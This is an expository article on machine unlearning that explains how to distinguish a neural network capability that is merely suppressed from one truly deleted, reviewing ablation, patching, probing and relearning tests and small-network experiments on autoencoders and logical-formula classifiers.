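# Suppression and deletion in neural networks: how to tell a hidden capability from one that is gone

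## What it means to hide a capability and what it means to lose it

A trained neural network can stop showing a capability through suppression or deletion. A capability is something the network can do on suitable inputs, such as recalling a fact or recognising a class of image. Suppression removes the behaviour from the output but leaves internal machinery that could produce it. Deletion removes that machinery too, so the network is like one that never acquired the capability. The two can look the same from outside. An image classifier that no longer labels anything a bird may have lost the ability to distinguish birds internally, or it may still distinguish them and discard the result at the last step. The difference matters because a suppressed capability can come back, for instance after a little more training or after someone removes the part that blocks it.

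The question of whether a capability is hidden or gone comes up most often in machine unlearning, which is further training or editing that aims to remove the effect of chosen data or knowledge from a network. Developers want to remove private records, copyrighted text and harmful material. They usually check the result by testing the network on that material and counting its errors. Suppression and deletion both produce errors, so the count cannot distinguish them, and researchers have turned to tests that examine or alter the network's internal workings.

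### The parts of a network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. The values that the neurons take on a given input are their activity (or activations), and a pattern of activity that carries a piece of information is a representation. Weights stay fixed while the network runs but activity changes with every input, so information can be missing from the activity while traces of it remain in the weights.

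Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a list of numbers for each token that successive layers revise. This running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, write the work of one layer in two steps (leaving out a rescaling operation):

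h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Both steps are additions, so a component cannot erase what an earlier one wrote into the stream. It can only add something that cancels it, and both the original contribution and its negative remain as terms in the sum. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

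During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this process on an already trained network, usually with a smaller and more specific dataset. If the loss depends only on outputs, a network that still computes a fact but outputs something else can have as low a loss as one that has lost the fact.

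### Three definitions of deletion

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal account for language models, which starts from a training procedure and a body of data. The forget set is the part of the data whose effect someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. An unlearning procedure changes the trained network so that, ideally, it behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. A network that was actually trained only on the retain set is called a reference model. Training one is too expensive for a large language model, so most studies use substitutes for it, and these reflect different ideas of what deletion is.

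One definition of deletion is that no layer carries any trace of the information. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, define it this way for image classifiers, as the complete removal of class-specific representations from all layers, and test for it by restoration, which a later section describes. This definition is convenient because it requires no reference model. But it has an odd consequence when the input reveals the information. Early layers pass on much of what is in a photograph of a bird, including the information that it shows a bird, so even a network that never trained on birds will probably carry some trace of it. The definition suits recalled facts better, because a question about the capital of France does not contain the answer.

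A second definition is that a capability is gone when nothing distinguishes the network from a reference model. This says what "gone" means for a network that must still function, but it leaves open which properties to compare. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two networks can give identical outputs on every item of the data and still have different representations. Because two training runs never end in quite the same place, they trained ten reference models from different random starting points and compared other networks' internal activity with that of these ten, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry. On images from the forgotten class, a further retrained network scored 0.800. A network treated with an unlearning method called SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the class, as it should, but scored 0.517, lower than the original network, which had forgotten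 nothing and scored 0.580.

Under the third definition, which is based on relearning, a capability has been deleted when the network needs as much data and training to relearn it as a network needs to learn it for the first time. This is the closest of the three definitions to the worry that capabilities may return. It too requires a reference model, to measure how much data and training first-time learning takes.

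These definitions can disagree about the same network. One of the classifiers that Jang and colleagues examined had been retrained on the retain set, which made it in effect a reference model. It failed their no-trace test because it had started from a general pretrained network and kept features from that pretraining, though one could object that a network with such a history is not a clean reference. The relearning-cost definition and the reference definition can also disagree. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, retrained unlearned models and a reference model on the same 20 examples for 50 update steps. Every unlearned model recovered more than the reference model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The MNIST models easily pass the relearning-cost test, but they still differ from the reference because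 they are harder to teach than a model that never learned. The figures come from single runs, so the sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

### Four tests

In ablation, researchers remove a component, or replace its activity with a neutral value such as zero or its average, and run the network again. If performance falls, the component was necessary for the behaviour. A capability that reappears after ablation was there all along, and the component was suppressing it.

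Activation patching replaces activity with values copied from another run or another model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Copying activity from the Italy run into the France run and checking whether the output moves from Paris towards Rome shows which components carry the difference between the two answers, but not which carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Barez and colleagues measure a component's importance as performance in the normal run minus performance in the patched run, where performance might be the logit of the right answer. A component that blocks the right answer therefore has negative importance. Ablation is the special case in which the replacement value is zero or another blank value.

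A probe is a separate model trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. The experimenter records the activity on many inputs, labels each input with the property to be predicted, trains a small model on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear, a weighted sum of the activations. Probing does not change the network, so it can only find correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. The activity a probe uses may play no part in producing the network's output.

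Relearning means fine-tuning the network after removal to see whether, and how fast, the capability returns. The choice of data matters because fine-tuning on the forget set supplies the same information that the test is checking for. So Xu and colleagues compare relearning on the forget set, on related data from the retain set and on unrelated text, each time with no more data than the forget set contained. A later section covers how much language models recover this way.

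### A network with two weights

A small constructed example shows how the tests differ. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight w1 to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by a second weight w2 to get the output, y = w2·w1·x. After training, w1 = 1 and w2 = 4, so the network's capability is to output 4 when the input is 1.

Any of three changes will silence it. The first is to add an inhibitory neuron, a neuron whose activity lowers the target output, with an input weight v1 = 1 and an output weight v2 = −4. Its contribution, v2·v1·x, cancels the original exactly. The second is to set w2 to 0, which cuts the connection from the hidden value to the output. The third is to set w1 to 0, which cuts the connection from the input to the hidden value. All three resulting networks output y = 0 for every x, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them. The table adds an untrained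 network for comparison, with an arbitrary small first weight and no connection to the output.

| Network | Weights | Hidden value at x = 1 | Output without the inhibitor | Output with the original's hidden value patched in | Sum of squared gradients | Output after one training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited | w1 = 1, w2 = 4, v1 = 1, v2 = −4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 1.36 |
| Output cut | w1 = 1, w2 = 0 | 1 | no inhibitor | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
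| Input cut | w1 = 0, w2 = 4 | 0 | no inhibitor | 4 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Untrained | w1 = 0.1, w2 = 0 | 0.1 | no inhibitor | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Ablation gives the clearest result. Removing the inhibitor restores y = 4 without any training, so the inhibited network's capability was clearly not deleted. The other networks have no inhibitor to remove.

Let x vary so that there is something for a probe to predict. In the inhibited network and the one with its output cut, the hidden value equals x, so a linear probe that multiplies it by 4 reproduces the old output exactly. In the network with its input cut, the hidden value is 0 for every x, so no probe on it can do better than a constant guess. Under the no-trace definition, applied to activity, only the network with its input cut counts as deletion.

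Patching suggests a different conclusion from probing. The original network's hidden value is 1. Copying that value into the network whose input is cut restores the output to 4, because the weight w2 = 4 is intact. The same patch changes nothing in the network whose output is cut, where the hidden value was already 1 but can't affect the output. So the network that fails the probe is the one that responds to the patch. But the patch supplied the missing value from outside, so the result shows only that the part of the network after the hidden value still works.

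The example is most misleading about relearning. Suppose we train the network to restore y = 4 at x = 1, using half the squared error, ½(y − 4)², as the loss. One step with learning rate η moves each weight by η(4 − y) times the gradient of y with respect to that weight. To a first approximation, the output then moves by η(4 − y) times the sum of the squares of those gradients. For the inhibited network, the gradients with respect to w1, w2, v1 and v2 are 4, 1, −4 and 1, so the sum is 16 + 1 + 16 + 1 = 34. With the output cut, the gradients are 0 and 1, and the sum is 1. With the input cut, they are 4 and 0, and the sum is 16. The last column gives the outputs after one step at a learning rate of 0.01.

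At the first step, the network with no trace of x in its hidden value thus relearns sixteen times faster than the one whose hidden value is intact. As long as the steps are small, w1² − w2² stays constant in a network with only these two weights, and the sum of squared gradients equals the square root of (w1² − w2²)² + 4y². This sum is √(256 + 4y²) with the input cut and √(1 + 4y²) with the output cut, so the network with the input cut relearns faster at every value of y on the way to 4.

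The size of the remaining weights sets the speed of relearning here. If the original network had had w1 = 4 and w2 = 1, it would have given the same output on every input, but the sums would be 16 with the output cut and 1 with the input cut, which reverses the ranking. Even in the inhibited network, relearning strengthens the old pathway as well as weakening the inhibitor. After the first step, the inhibitor's contribution has shrunk from −4 to about −3.33, while the old pathway's has grown from 4 to about 4.69, larger than it ever was.

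The untrained network learns more slowly than any of the silenced networks, so none of them counts as deletion under the relearning-cost definition, including the one that satisfies the no-trace definition. But a reference model with good general features may also learn quickly, so fast relearning does not always mean that some of the old capability remains. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) addresses this in image classifiers by comparing each unlearned network's recovery with that of a matched network retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods left the class substantially recoverable, but recovery exceeded the retrained network's for only some of them. For the others, easy relearning is not evidence that anything specific to the class survived.

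### What a successful probe has read

The probe's success in the two-weight network may not show that the network kept what it learned. If the network learned anything, it was the factor 4. Cutting the output removes that factor and leaves a hidden value that is just a copy of the input, so the probe succeeds only because it learned its own factor of 4 in training. A probe could also succeed on the untrained network by multiplying by 40. When the input is cut instead, the probe fails even though the learned 4 is still in w2.

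Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To address this, they propose a control task, a made-up task that only the probe could have learned. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo's training could not have taught it these assignments, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

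A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely changed its score on the real tags (97.2%) and lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6%. Similarly, in unlearning research, a probe trained on the "forgotten" answers may have learned them from its own labels. It helps to test the probe on facts absent from its training and to train the same probe on a reference model.

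*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are artificial because they give each word a fixed random tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, and the best model for such a task just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels cannot be recovered from a representation. In a sense they can, if the representation makes it easy to identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes weighing a probe's complexity against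 its accuracy, to measure how easily the information can be extracted rather than only whether it can be.

Researchers still use controls, and the better ones target a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported in the main text did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position can't be the whole explanation. This control does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, which would take an intervention such as patching.

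### What a failed test leaves open

When a probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot detect. Suppose two hidden neurons each take the value 0 or 1, and the property of interest is whether they differ. A linear probe fails because no weighted sum of the two values with a single cut-off classifies all four combinations correctly, but a probe with one small hidden layer succeeds. A probe on one layer also doesn't show whether other layers contain the information.

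Ablation can fail because of redundancy. If the two-weight network has two inhibitors of −4 each and its output turns negative sums into zero, the sum is −4 and the output is 0. Removing either inhibitor raises the sum to 0, so the output is still 0, and an experimenter who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Only removing both brings back the 4. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a network may have used information even if its behaviour doesn't change when an experimenter erases that information from a representation, since a second copy or another pathway may take its place. In real networks, other components may also change their activity in response to the ablation, which a later section covers as self-repair.

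Relearning can fail for reasons unrelated to what the network has kept. If w1 and w2 are both 0, every gradient is 0, so training never changes the output. The untrained network in the table, however, starts from w1 = 0.1 and would eventually reach 4. In a real network, a different learning rate, other data or a longer run can also change the result.

Comparison with reference models is one-sided in the same way, and Yong and colleagues built this into their decision rule. They call a network detectably inconsistent with retraining if it falls outside the range of its retrained references, and otherwise report only that they detected no signature. They explicitly decline to treat the absence of a signature as proof of complete forgetting, because another measurement on the same network might still find a difference.

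## Two small networks in which the hidden feature can be read directly

In a large model, researchers have to work out which weights carry a capability before they can ask what happened to it. Two papers avoid this problem by using networks small enough to examine weight by weight. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a network to output 16 quantities and then trained it to stop outputting one. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas and then made them forget parts of those formulas.

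### Sixteen features in four values

The network that Samanta and colleagues used is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a smaller number of values. The input x is a list of 16 numbers, called features. Each feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A present feature has a magnitude between 0.2 and 1, and an absent one is 0. An encoder turns the list into four hidden values, and a decoder turns those back into 16 outputs:

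h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

E and U are tables of weights, b is a list of 16 constants (biases) added to the outputs, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has its own column of four numbers in E, which gives the direction in which the feature moves the hidden state. The feature to be silenced, B, has column e_B and magnitude x_B. It contributes exactly e_B·x_B to the hidden state, so no probe is needed to find its contribution.

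Four values have room for only four mutually perpendicular directions, so the 16 features have to overlap if the network is to represent them all. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call storing more features than there are dimensions "superposition". The simplest case has two features and one hidden value, h = x_A − x_B, with outputs ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B. The two features point in exactly opposite directions and are called an antipodal pair. If only A is present, at 0.7, then h = 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. The outputs are also correct if only B is present. They are wrong when both are present. For example, if A is 0.7 and B is 0.5, then h = 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0. But if each feature occurs independently in one input out of ten, both occur together in only one out of a hundred.

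Elhage and colleagues describe a trade-off that will matter later in this section. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum is the benefit of representing features, and it is smallest when every direction has length 1. The second is the cost of interference, which grows as directions overlap. With a ReLU, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU clips the unwanted negative output. This makes antipodal pairs attractive. A network may also leave some features out. *Emergent phases of superposition*, a later study of the same kind of network, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), counts a feature as unrepresented when the length of its direction is close to zero.

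In most of their experiments, Samanta and colleagues imposed the antipodal arrangement by giving A and B opposite encoder columns of length 0.2. They also ran ordinary training 1,200 times to see whether the arrangement would arise without being imposed, and it sometimes did. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It ended below −0.9 in 13 of 240 runs when A and B occurred independently and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Keeping A and B apart also made each of them rarer, which may explain part of the increase.

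### Why removing B also removes A

After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, Samanta and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder on a new loss:

L = average of [(1/16) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + x̂_B²]

The first term still rewards accurate reconstruction of every feature, including B. The second penalises any output for B, with 16 times the weight that B has in the first. If B's true magnitude is t, the part of the loss that involves B is lowest when its output is t/17. Dividing a well-trained B output by 17 would therefore satisfy this loss and leave B as easy to detect as before. Instead, training mostly ended with B's output clipped to zero on almost every input. When the sum entering the ReLU is negative for every input, the gradient is also zero, so training can stall even though a small positive output would give a lower loss.

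Another way to silence B is to edit the hidden state h by projecting out B's direction, which means subtracting the part of h that lies along it. If ρ is the cosine between the directions of A and B, this leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of A's squared length, which is three quarters at ρ = −0.5 and zero at ρ = −1.

A more careful linear edit can remove B and leave A unchanged, unless the two directions are parallel or opposite. But Samanta and colleagues prove that any such edit must stretch some other direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is about 1.15 at ρ = −0.5 and about 7.1 at ρ = −0.99. At ρ = −1 no linear edit works, because a linear map that sends a direction to zero also sends its opposite to zero.

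They compared these edits with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a widely used linear eraser. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess about a concept, under any convex loss, exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Because the 16 features are independent, the only direction in which the hidden state correlates with the presence of B is e_B. LEACE has to send that direction to zero, and A's direction with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer eraser, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance between the representation and the label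 of another task. SPLINCE could not preserve A here either, because the covariance with A lies along the same axis.

In 30 antipodal models, LEACE raised the average squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0440, and projecting out B's direction raised it to 0.0457. A network that always output 0 for A would have an expected error of about 0.041, so both edits destroyed A as thoroughly as B. Training the decoder with the encoder frozen left the error on A at 0.0203, because each output has its own weights and changing B's can't affect the others. LEACE's damage to A is consistent with its guarantee, which covers linear prediction of the erased concept and the size of the edit, but not the effect on other features.

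### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues measured detection of B by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen input containing B gets a higher B output than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

In 100 antipodal models, suppression left B's AUROC at 0.505. Resetting only B's bias to its saved value from before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. The experimenters used separate inputs without B to set a detection threshold, aiming for 1% false alarms. At that threshold, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B, with 1.09% false alarms. Recovery was partial, and in a related set of 30 models, restoring the bias brought the AUROC back to 0.820, compared with 0.853 before suppression. Restoring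 B's decoder weights without the bias gave only 0.557, so the bias accounted for most of the suppression.

When an input contains only B, at magnitude m, the sum that enters B's ReLU is q·m + b_B, where q measures how strongly B acts on its own output. When the input contains only A, the sum is −q·m + b_B, because A's direction is the negative of B's. In all 100 models, q was positive after suppression. For example, if q = 1 and b_B = −1.2, inputs with only B give sums between −1.0 and −0.2, and inputs with only A give sums between −2.2 and −1.4. The ReLU turns all these sums into zero, even though B's are higher. Raising the bias to 0 makes B's sums positive and leaves A's negative.

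Another patch also makes the output rise, and it fails in an instructive way. Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, so that a large negative sum became a large positive output. In the illustration, inputs with only B now give between 0.2 and 1.0, an input with no features at all gives 1.2, and inputs with only A give between 1.4 and 2.2. The patched output is lowest when B is present. The measurements on the 100 models show the same reversal:

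| Intervention | AUROC for B | Squared error when B is present | Squared error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.0000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.9119 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.0014 |

On inputs that contain B, the two patches have nearly the same error, so an experimenter who tested only those inputs would conclude that both had recovered B about equally well. Inputs without B serve as negative controls. The absolute-value patch fails on these, with an average output for B of 0.766 on a completely empty input. Its AUROC of 0.159 is well below the 0.5 expected from a network without information about B. Reversing the ranking would give 0.841, so the patch reads a useful signal with the wrong sign.

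A small transformer experiment in the paper's appendix lacks the same control, and Samanta and colleagues draw no conclusion about recovery from it. Raising the output bias of a suppressed token increased its average probability from 0.003061 to 0.003465, but raising a token's bias mathematically increases its probability regardless of what information the network contains.

Even the correct patch could not have recovered B completely. The antipodal pair contributes e_B(x_B − x_A) to the hidden state, which therefore preserves only the difference between their magnitudes. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same hidden state as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, if the other features are equal, so no decoder can recover the right value of B for both. A bias also shifts all the sums for B by the same amount, so it cannot restore their order when other features have changed it. With the bias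 restored, the AUROC for distinguishing inputs containing only B from inputs containing only A was 0.946. Adding unrelated background features reduced it to 0.840.

Recovery through the bias did not depend on the antipodal arrangement. Average AUROC after restoration stayed between 0.810 and 0.817 across 15 angles from opposite to perpendicular. Other changes to the network weakened recovery. In 30 models that had learned their own encoders, average AUROC was 0.795 before suppression, 0.540 after it and only 0.658 with the bias restored. With a trainable layer inserted between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias gave 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression, because suppression had also changed the inserted layer. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small negative values through, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the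 output still indicated B, with AUROC almost unchanged at 0.851.

### When the encoder can change

A frozen encoder cannot change its representation, so these results do not show that training tends to leave B in place. Samanta and colleagues repeated suppression with a trainable encoder. When the encoder learned at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's column fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. At a tenth of the decoder's rate, the encoder lost nearly as much, with a column length of 0.0126 and a probe score of 0.528. At a hundredth of the rate, B's column kept most of its length (0.1623) and the probe still scored 0.806.

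To test whether the penalty on B's output caused this shrinkage, the experimenters took 30 networks that had been suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each in different ways. The first copy trained only on the 15 other outputs, with B present in the inputs as usual. The second trained on the same outputs, but with B always set to zero. The third trained only on B's own output, including the penalty.

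| Training after suppression | Length of B's column | Linear probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Other outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Other outputs, B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training only the other outputs, with no loss on B's own output, shrank B's column to almost nothing. Training B's output alone barely shortened the column. Setting B to zero in the inputs prevented the shrinkage, because the gradient for B's column is then zero. The probe's score still fell to 0.702, because the columns of other features had moved and obscured B. An experimenter who looked only at the probe could have mistaken this drop for a weakening of B.

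The explanation goes back to the trade-off between benefit and interference. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden state can't help predict them and only disturbs the outputs that report them. In ordinary training, the benefit of reporting B pays for the disturbance. When the network no longer gains from reporting B, only the cost is left. Samanta and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let v be B's column, σ² the variance of B's magnitude and L_R(v) the average error on the other outputs. Then

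L_R(v) = L_R(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where n = 16 and the matrix H records how strongly the other outputs respond to movement in each hidden direction. The error with B in the hidden state equals the error without it plus a penalty that grows with the square of v. The proof splits each output error into a part that would exist anyway and a part due to B's fluctuation around its average. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because B is independent of everything else. If training follows the gradient in small steps and the rest of the network stays fixed, v shrinks exponentially in every direction that the other outputs respond to. It stays as it was in any direction they ignore.

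The theorem makes two restrictive assumptions, that B is independent of the retained features and that its presence doesn't affect which ReLUs are on. In the experiment, the other weights also changed during training, so the theorem doesn't describe the exact path the weights took. The three-way comparison is stronger evidence for the cause than the theorem, but it covers only a feature unrelated to the retained ones. If B helped predict A, training on A could preserve part of B's contribution.

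The hidden feature was still partly readable after suppression, although the shrinkage by a factor of about 80 and the linear probe's score of 0.508 suggest deletion. A more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, can pick out narrow ranges of values. It scored 0.931 before suppression and 0.718 after training on the other outputs. Adding noise at 10% of the typical size of the original hidden state lowered the second score to 0.506, whereas the same noise had lowered the first only to 0.915.

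The surviving information about B may come mainly from inputs in which the other 15 features are all absent, which make up about 21% of inputs (0.9¹⁵). The encoder has no bias, so an input with no features gives a hidden state of exactly zero. An input with only B gives a tiny but non-zero state, which a decision tree can separate from zero but a single linear cut-off largely cannot. A probe that perfectly ranked the inputs without the other 15 features and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.68, not far from the observed 0.718. If so, slight noise would hide most of the surviving information. B has still not been deleted under the no-trace definition, though the tree analysis was exploratory.

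### Networks trained on logical formulas

Kodama and colleagues studied the capability to recognise a pattern. Their networks receive a list of variables, each true or false, and must compute whether a formula is true. One formula has 16 variables in four groups of four, and it is true if every variable in at least one group is true. Kodama and colleagues treat each group, called a clause, as a concept that the network can learn and forget.

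They used a method for reading such networks from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). It sorts weights and biases by sign and looks for patterns across neurons that the variables of one clause share. Positive neurons, which have positive weights to the output, detect clauses. For example, a neuron could add up the four variables of a clause, counting true as 1, and subtract 3. After a ReLU, its activity is 1 if all four are true and 0 otherwise. But one neuron may serve several clauses. If it added up eight variables from two clauses, two true variables from each would also activate it, although neither clause is satisfied. Negative neurons correct such false positives by responding to variables that belong to no satisfied clause and lowering the output. They are part of the original capability, unlike the inhibitory neurons that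 unlearning can create in language models, which a later section covers.

The experimenters applied three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the target clause, the reverse of ordinary training. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, records how its weights change and subtracts that change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original's output probabilities on data without the target clause. They tuned each method on one formula, choosing settings that brought the true-positive rate (the share of inputs satisfying a clause that the network labels as true) to 0 for the target clause and kept it as high as possible for the others.

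They measured the cosine distance between each clause's weights before and after silencing to see what had changed inside the networks. A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are perpendicular. They then fine-tuned the silenced networks for up to 60 steps on the target clause, the other clauses or all of them, and recorded when the true-positive rate for the target reached 80%. The table gives the results for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

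| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Steps to recover: target data | Steps to recover: other clauses | Steps to recover: all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

The step counts are medians. For gradient ascent with other clauses, 37 must be the median of only the runs that recovered, since more than half did not. The paper uses "steps" and "epochs" for the same quantity, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

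Gradient ascent and the task-vector method silenced the clause while hardly changing the direction of its weights, so the pattern that identifies the clause remained, as B's direction did in the frozen autoencoder. Distillation produced very different weights, and the distilled networks failed to recover the clause in 60 steps even with data that included it. This failure is better evidence that the clause is absent than the difference in weights, because two networks trained on the whole formula from different random starts might differ just as much.

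### Reviving a clause with unrelated clauses

The column for other clauses shows that, after gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, many networks surprisingly began to recognise the target clause again, although the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. Kodama and colleagues were following up an effect in image generators. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), George and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning an unlearned generator on arbitrary concepts revived the erased ones under every method they examined.

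Two explanations seemed possible. Unlearning might leave the network so close to its earlier state that almost any small change would undo it. Or training on the other clauses might push the weights back in a specific direction, because the original network used partly the same features for all clauses. To distinguish between these, the experimenters took the weights linking one neuron to one clause's variables and computed the vector d₀ from the unlearned weights to the original ones, and the vector d_f from the unlearned weights to the fine-tuned ones. The parallel fraction is the length of the part of d_f parallel to d₀, divided by the length of d_f.

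When clauses had separate variables and the network was fine-tuned on unrelated clauses, the parallel fraction averaged over 13 settings was between 0.98 and 1.00 after task-vector unlearning and between 0.96 and 0.99 after gradient ascent. A random direction would average roughly 0.3 to 0.4, because the vectors have only four to eight entries. Kodama and colleagues conclude that training tends to restore the original encoding and that random drift does not explain the recovery well.

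The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The parallel fraction is calculated from lengths, so it has no sign, and weights that moved further away from the original along the same line would also score 1. The variables of a clause also play interchangeable roles, so any training that acts on a clause will tend to change all its weights at a neuron by similar amounts, and two such changes are parallel whatever caused them. The fraction was close to 1 for the control clauses too. Formulas whose clauses share variables provide separate support for the idea of shared features. In these formulas, the proportion of runs that failed to recover from other clauses fell from 54% to 17% for gradient ascent and from 17% to zero for the task-vector method, although 94% of distilled networks failed even then.

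A more serious gap is that the recovery results include true-positive rates but no false-positive rates, although the experimenters describe measuring both. A network that labelled every input as true would have a true-positive rate of 100%. If the samples for fine-tuning on the target or on other clauses were all true examples, training would reward labelling everything as true, and the result could resemble the absolute-value patch more than the restored bias. This is less of a problem for fine-tuning on all clauses if the original dataset included false examples, as seems likely. The methods also differ most under fine-tuning on all clauses, with recovery in 9 or 10 steps after gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction and none after distillation.

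Neither the main experiments nor the appendix include a network that learns the target clause from scratch under the same fine-tuning settings, so we cannot say whether 7 steps is fast or slow under the relearning-cost definition. The distilled network is the closest substitute, since it started from random weights and never trained on the target clause. It needed 17 steps on target data, against 7 and 10 for the others, which suggests a modest saving. But it had already learned the other clauses, and Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding may be unusually hard to extend. A fresh network might therefore need more or fewer steps than the distilled one.

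### Opposite effects of training on other material

In both experiments, a small change to the weights suppressed the output but left the underlying pattern in place. Further training on other material weakened the hidden feature almost to nothing in the autoencoder, but could bring the hidden clause back in the formula networks.

The difference may come from how the target relates to the network's remaining tasks. Each feature in the autoencoder has its own output, so a suppressed B doesn't help the other features and only interferes with them. In the formula networks, all clauses feed a single output, and one neuron can serve several clauses, so an update that makes the network answer "true" more readily for one clause can do the same for another. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it fits the higher recovery rates when clauses share variables. It also implies that the effect of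 retaining other knowledge on a suppressed capability depends on how the two are related.

Both groups are cautious about extending their results to larger networks. Kodama and colleagues leave open when and why unrelated data restores an old encoding, and whether this also happens in models used in practice. Samanta and colleagues point out that their target is a known input coordinate in synthetic data, that their theorem is conditional, and that restoring the bias requires a saved copy of its earlier value. They do not claim that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. They write that testing this would require a capable pretrained model, explicit objectives for forgetting and retaining, inputs with and without the target, and controls for restoration or relearning.

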